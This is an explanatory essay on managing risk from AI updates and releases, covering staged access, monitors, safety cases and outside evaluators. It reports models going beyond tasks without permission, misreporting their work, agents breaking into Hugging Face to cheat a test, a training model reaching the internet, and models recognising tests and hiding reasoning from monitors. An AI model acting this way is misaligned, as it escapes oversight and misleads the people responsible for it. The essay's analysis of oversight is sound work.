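A clean record applies only to the version of a system that produced it. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a doctor who enters a patient's symptoms into a diagnostic program and accepts its diagnosis. After the developer updates the program, she enters identical symptoms for another patient and gets a different diagnosis. She can't tell whether it is better or worse than the old one. Hatherley calls this *update opacity*, the inability of users to understand how or why an update has changed a system. The same problem can arise between two hospitals at the same time if each updates its own copy with local data.

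Training a model on new data can cause surprises such as emergent misalignment, and it sometimes makes the model less accurate. Even an update that improves the model overall can do harm, because people who use a system regularly learn when to trust it, and what they learned may no longer hold after the update. Hatherley cites experiments in which the joint performance of people and a model fell sharply after an update and recovered only as the users learned about the new version.

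A system's past record can guarantee little once the system is updated. For example, a system might have run perfectly for so long that nobody doubts it. Suppose an update has a 90% chance of leaving everything important unchanged and a 10% chance of producing what is in effect a new system, with a 20% chance of a serious fault. The updated system then has a 2% chance of such a fault, and a longer record for the old version would not reduce it. With an update like this every month, the chance that at least one introduces a serious fault within a year is about 22%.

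A deployed system needs updates because its surroundings change and security flaws must be fixed. If a hospital replaces its records software or begins to treat a different population, an unchanged model may become less accurate. Developers can limit the risk of an update by running the old and new versions on the same cases, giving the new one to a few users first, and keeping the old one ready to restore.

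Comparing versions can prevent a bad release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. The new model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It was less honest with users about what it had done and more inclined to go beyond its task without asking permission. Anyone relying on the older model's record would have expected the new one to be at least as good.

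### Staged release of AI models

OpenAI develops and deploys new models in stages, much like a drug trial. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), researchers train and test a model in isolated computing environments, then employees use it for practical work, and finally outsiders get access. Each move to the next stage requires a safety review. But unlike a drug, which can't affect anyone until someone takes it, a model that can use tools may do damage while researchers are still training it.

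OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how staged access worked for one model. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, it took unwanted actions that existing tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access.

OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of the model's actions, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. When OpenAI repeated a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored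 limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

This is good evidence for staged access, since employees ran into the problems before the public could. The evidence that the repairs worked is weaker, because OpenAI tested the safeguards on the kind of failures they were built to catch and judged the severity of the misses itself. A few weeks of limited use without incident also can't establish that the failure rate is very low.

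In the same month, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

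OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains how the company then extended it. The new system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule settles in advance what to do when the evidence is ambiguous, whereas Merck and the regulators had no such rule when the naproxen trial came out.

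Later results suggest that OpenAI can now respond fairly quickly. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the July incident with its new monitoring. The alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the point when they broke into Hugging Face. The people who built the monitor already knew about that incident, so a new one in September is a better test. A model in training reached the live internet, the monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing it three minutes later.

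OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company now has a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is fast enough for an attack that takes 30 hours, but it would be less useful against one that takes ten minutes, because someone might not give the order in time. It also can't recover data that has already left.

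David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, thinks this approach is too risky. He argues that fixing problems as they appear will fail once AI agents act autonomously, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He wants laboratories to have overlapping protections like those of nuclear plants and busy airports. His objection is strongest for irreversible harms, because people can't learn from a first failure that they don't survive. But people have to observe smaller failures to know what the protections should cover.

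### When models recognise tests

Monitoring AI models depends heavily on the models behaving the same way in tests and in real use, which is becoming harder to assume. The International AI Safety Report noted in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish between the two. A model can learn to do this in training without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers deliberately programmed to recognize emissions tests.

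This can make a seemingly good test much less useful. Suppose a test catches 95% of the faulty systems that don't recognise it, but half of all faulty systems do recognise it and behave well. It then catches only 47.5% of faulty systems. In the example at the start of this section, waiting for this test would be worth 2.75, less than the 6 from committing now. But if a faulty system caused a loss of 100 instead of 50, committing now would be worth −4 and going ahead only after a clean test would be worth −2.5. Both values are negative, so the regulator should withhold the system until a better test is available.

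Written reasoning has also become a less dependable source of warnings. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and monitors read these steps for signs of unsafe behaviour, but a model can leave out the steps that would reveal it. OpenAI now measures how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before release. It has also proposed that the programs that grade a model in training should not see its reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to produce it even when its behaviour is harmful.

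Developers have two partial remedies. They can examine the inside of the model as well as its answers, though interpretability methods still miss things. They can also monitor real use, much as the researchers tested Volkswagen's cars on the road. If they monitor all of it, the model has no unobserved setting in which to behave differently. OpenAI says it monitors its most advanced models in most settings inside and outside the company. Even so, a model may behave well for months only because it has not yet encountered the situation in which it would do harm.

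### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. As Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, engineers developed the practice in industries where failures can kill people. A laboratory might claim, for example, that a training run will not harm anyone outside the company. It could support this by claiming that the model can't reach the internet and that staff would notice and stop an escape before it did damage. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as attempts to break the isolation and records of how quickly staff responded to practice alarms. Writing the argument down makes it easier to find claims with little evidence.

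In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue training a frontier model by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. By November, it reported that it had introduced them.

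OpenAI's guidelines include some protection against wishful thinking. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the training team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the team must answer it. Any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set limits beyond which they may not proceed. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model's later use inside or outside the company would need a separate argument.

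A safety case can look thorough and still be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious fire hazards. The dissenting report is a sensible response to the danger of such mistakes, although its author and the people with a veto all work for a company that wants to release the model.

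### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have less reason than a developer's own staff to explain away a bad sign. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, roughly the access that its own risk staff have. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the terms. The researchers have company laptops and office space, and employees may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture. Anthropic can't prevent METR from publishing its conclusions. It can redact a few narrow categories of information, but METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

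Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison counts against the arrangement. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Bank inspectors have larger teams, long-established procedures and the backing of an authority that can order a bank to act. METR can publish its findings, but Anthropic decides whether to act on them.

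OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi examines them in detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models.

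thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the access falls well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. The assessments are short, the evaluators can talk only to certain people, and none of them has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed objected that this would make it easy for the company to hide problems. That doesn't show that it is hiding any, but evaluators are much less useful when the company they examine decides where they may look.

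Payment can also compromise independence. Tom's Guide points out that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture, already its business partner, to evaluate it. METR avoided that conflict of interest, but both companies' schemes are voluntary, so either company can end its own.

### The price of delay and false alarms

Delaying a useful product can lead to deaths. In the late 1980s, people dying of AIDS protested that American regulators were taking too long to approve new drugs. In 1992 the regulators introduced faster approval for drugs that treat serious illnesses. A company could get approval based on an early sign, such as a change in blood cells that probably meant patients would live longer. In return, it had to continue its trials and accept that the regulators might withdraw the drug. This works well only if companies finish those trials promptly, and some have not.

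Caution also raises AI developers' expenses and slows their work. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors. It also says its new security standards have caused great cost and delay in its research. Some of that delay affects safety research, so OpenAI gave that research priority when it moved projects to more secure systems. A company can measure such delays far more easily than it can estimate how much harm its precautions prevented.

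Monitoring for rare events also produces many false alarms. Suppose ten of a million sessions are dangerous, and a monitor catches nine of them but also flags one in 1,000 harmless sessions. It would raise about 1,009 alarms, fewer than 1% of them real, and staff who spent half an hour on each would need about 500 hours. A slower automatic check of those alarms might dismiss 99% of the false ones, but also one of the nine real ones, leaving about 18 for people to examine. OpenAI's monitoring works in stages for much the same reason.

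People who receive too many false alarms may start to ignore them, as nurses sometimes do with bedside monitors. An automatic pause solves that problem, but each false alarm then stops the work, so developers want a less sensitive monitor. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor for the long-running model deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt less. The company says it did this without weakening the safeguards. To check that, an outsider would need to know how many real problems each version missed, as well as how many interruptions it avoided.

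Competition makes waiting harder, because a laboratory that pauses alone may fall behind one that doesn't. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes the company's suggestion that all developers accept common thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. OpenAI wants the first check to assess how well people can monitor a model. It has not said exactly where the threshold should be or what a developer would have to show to pass.
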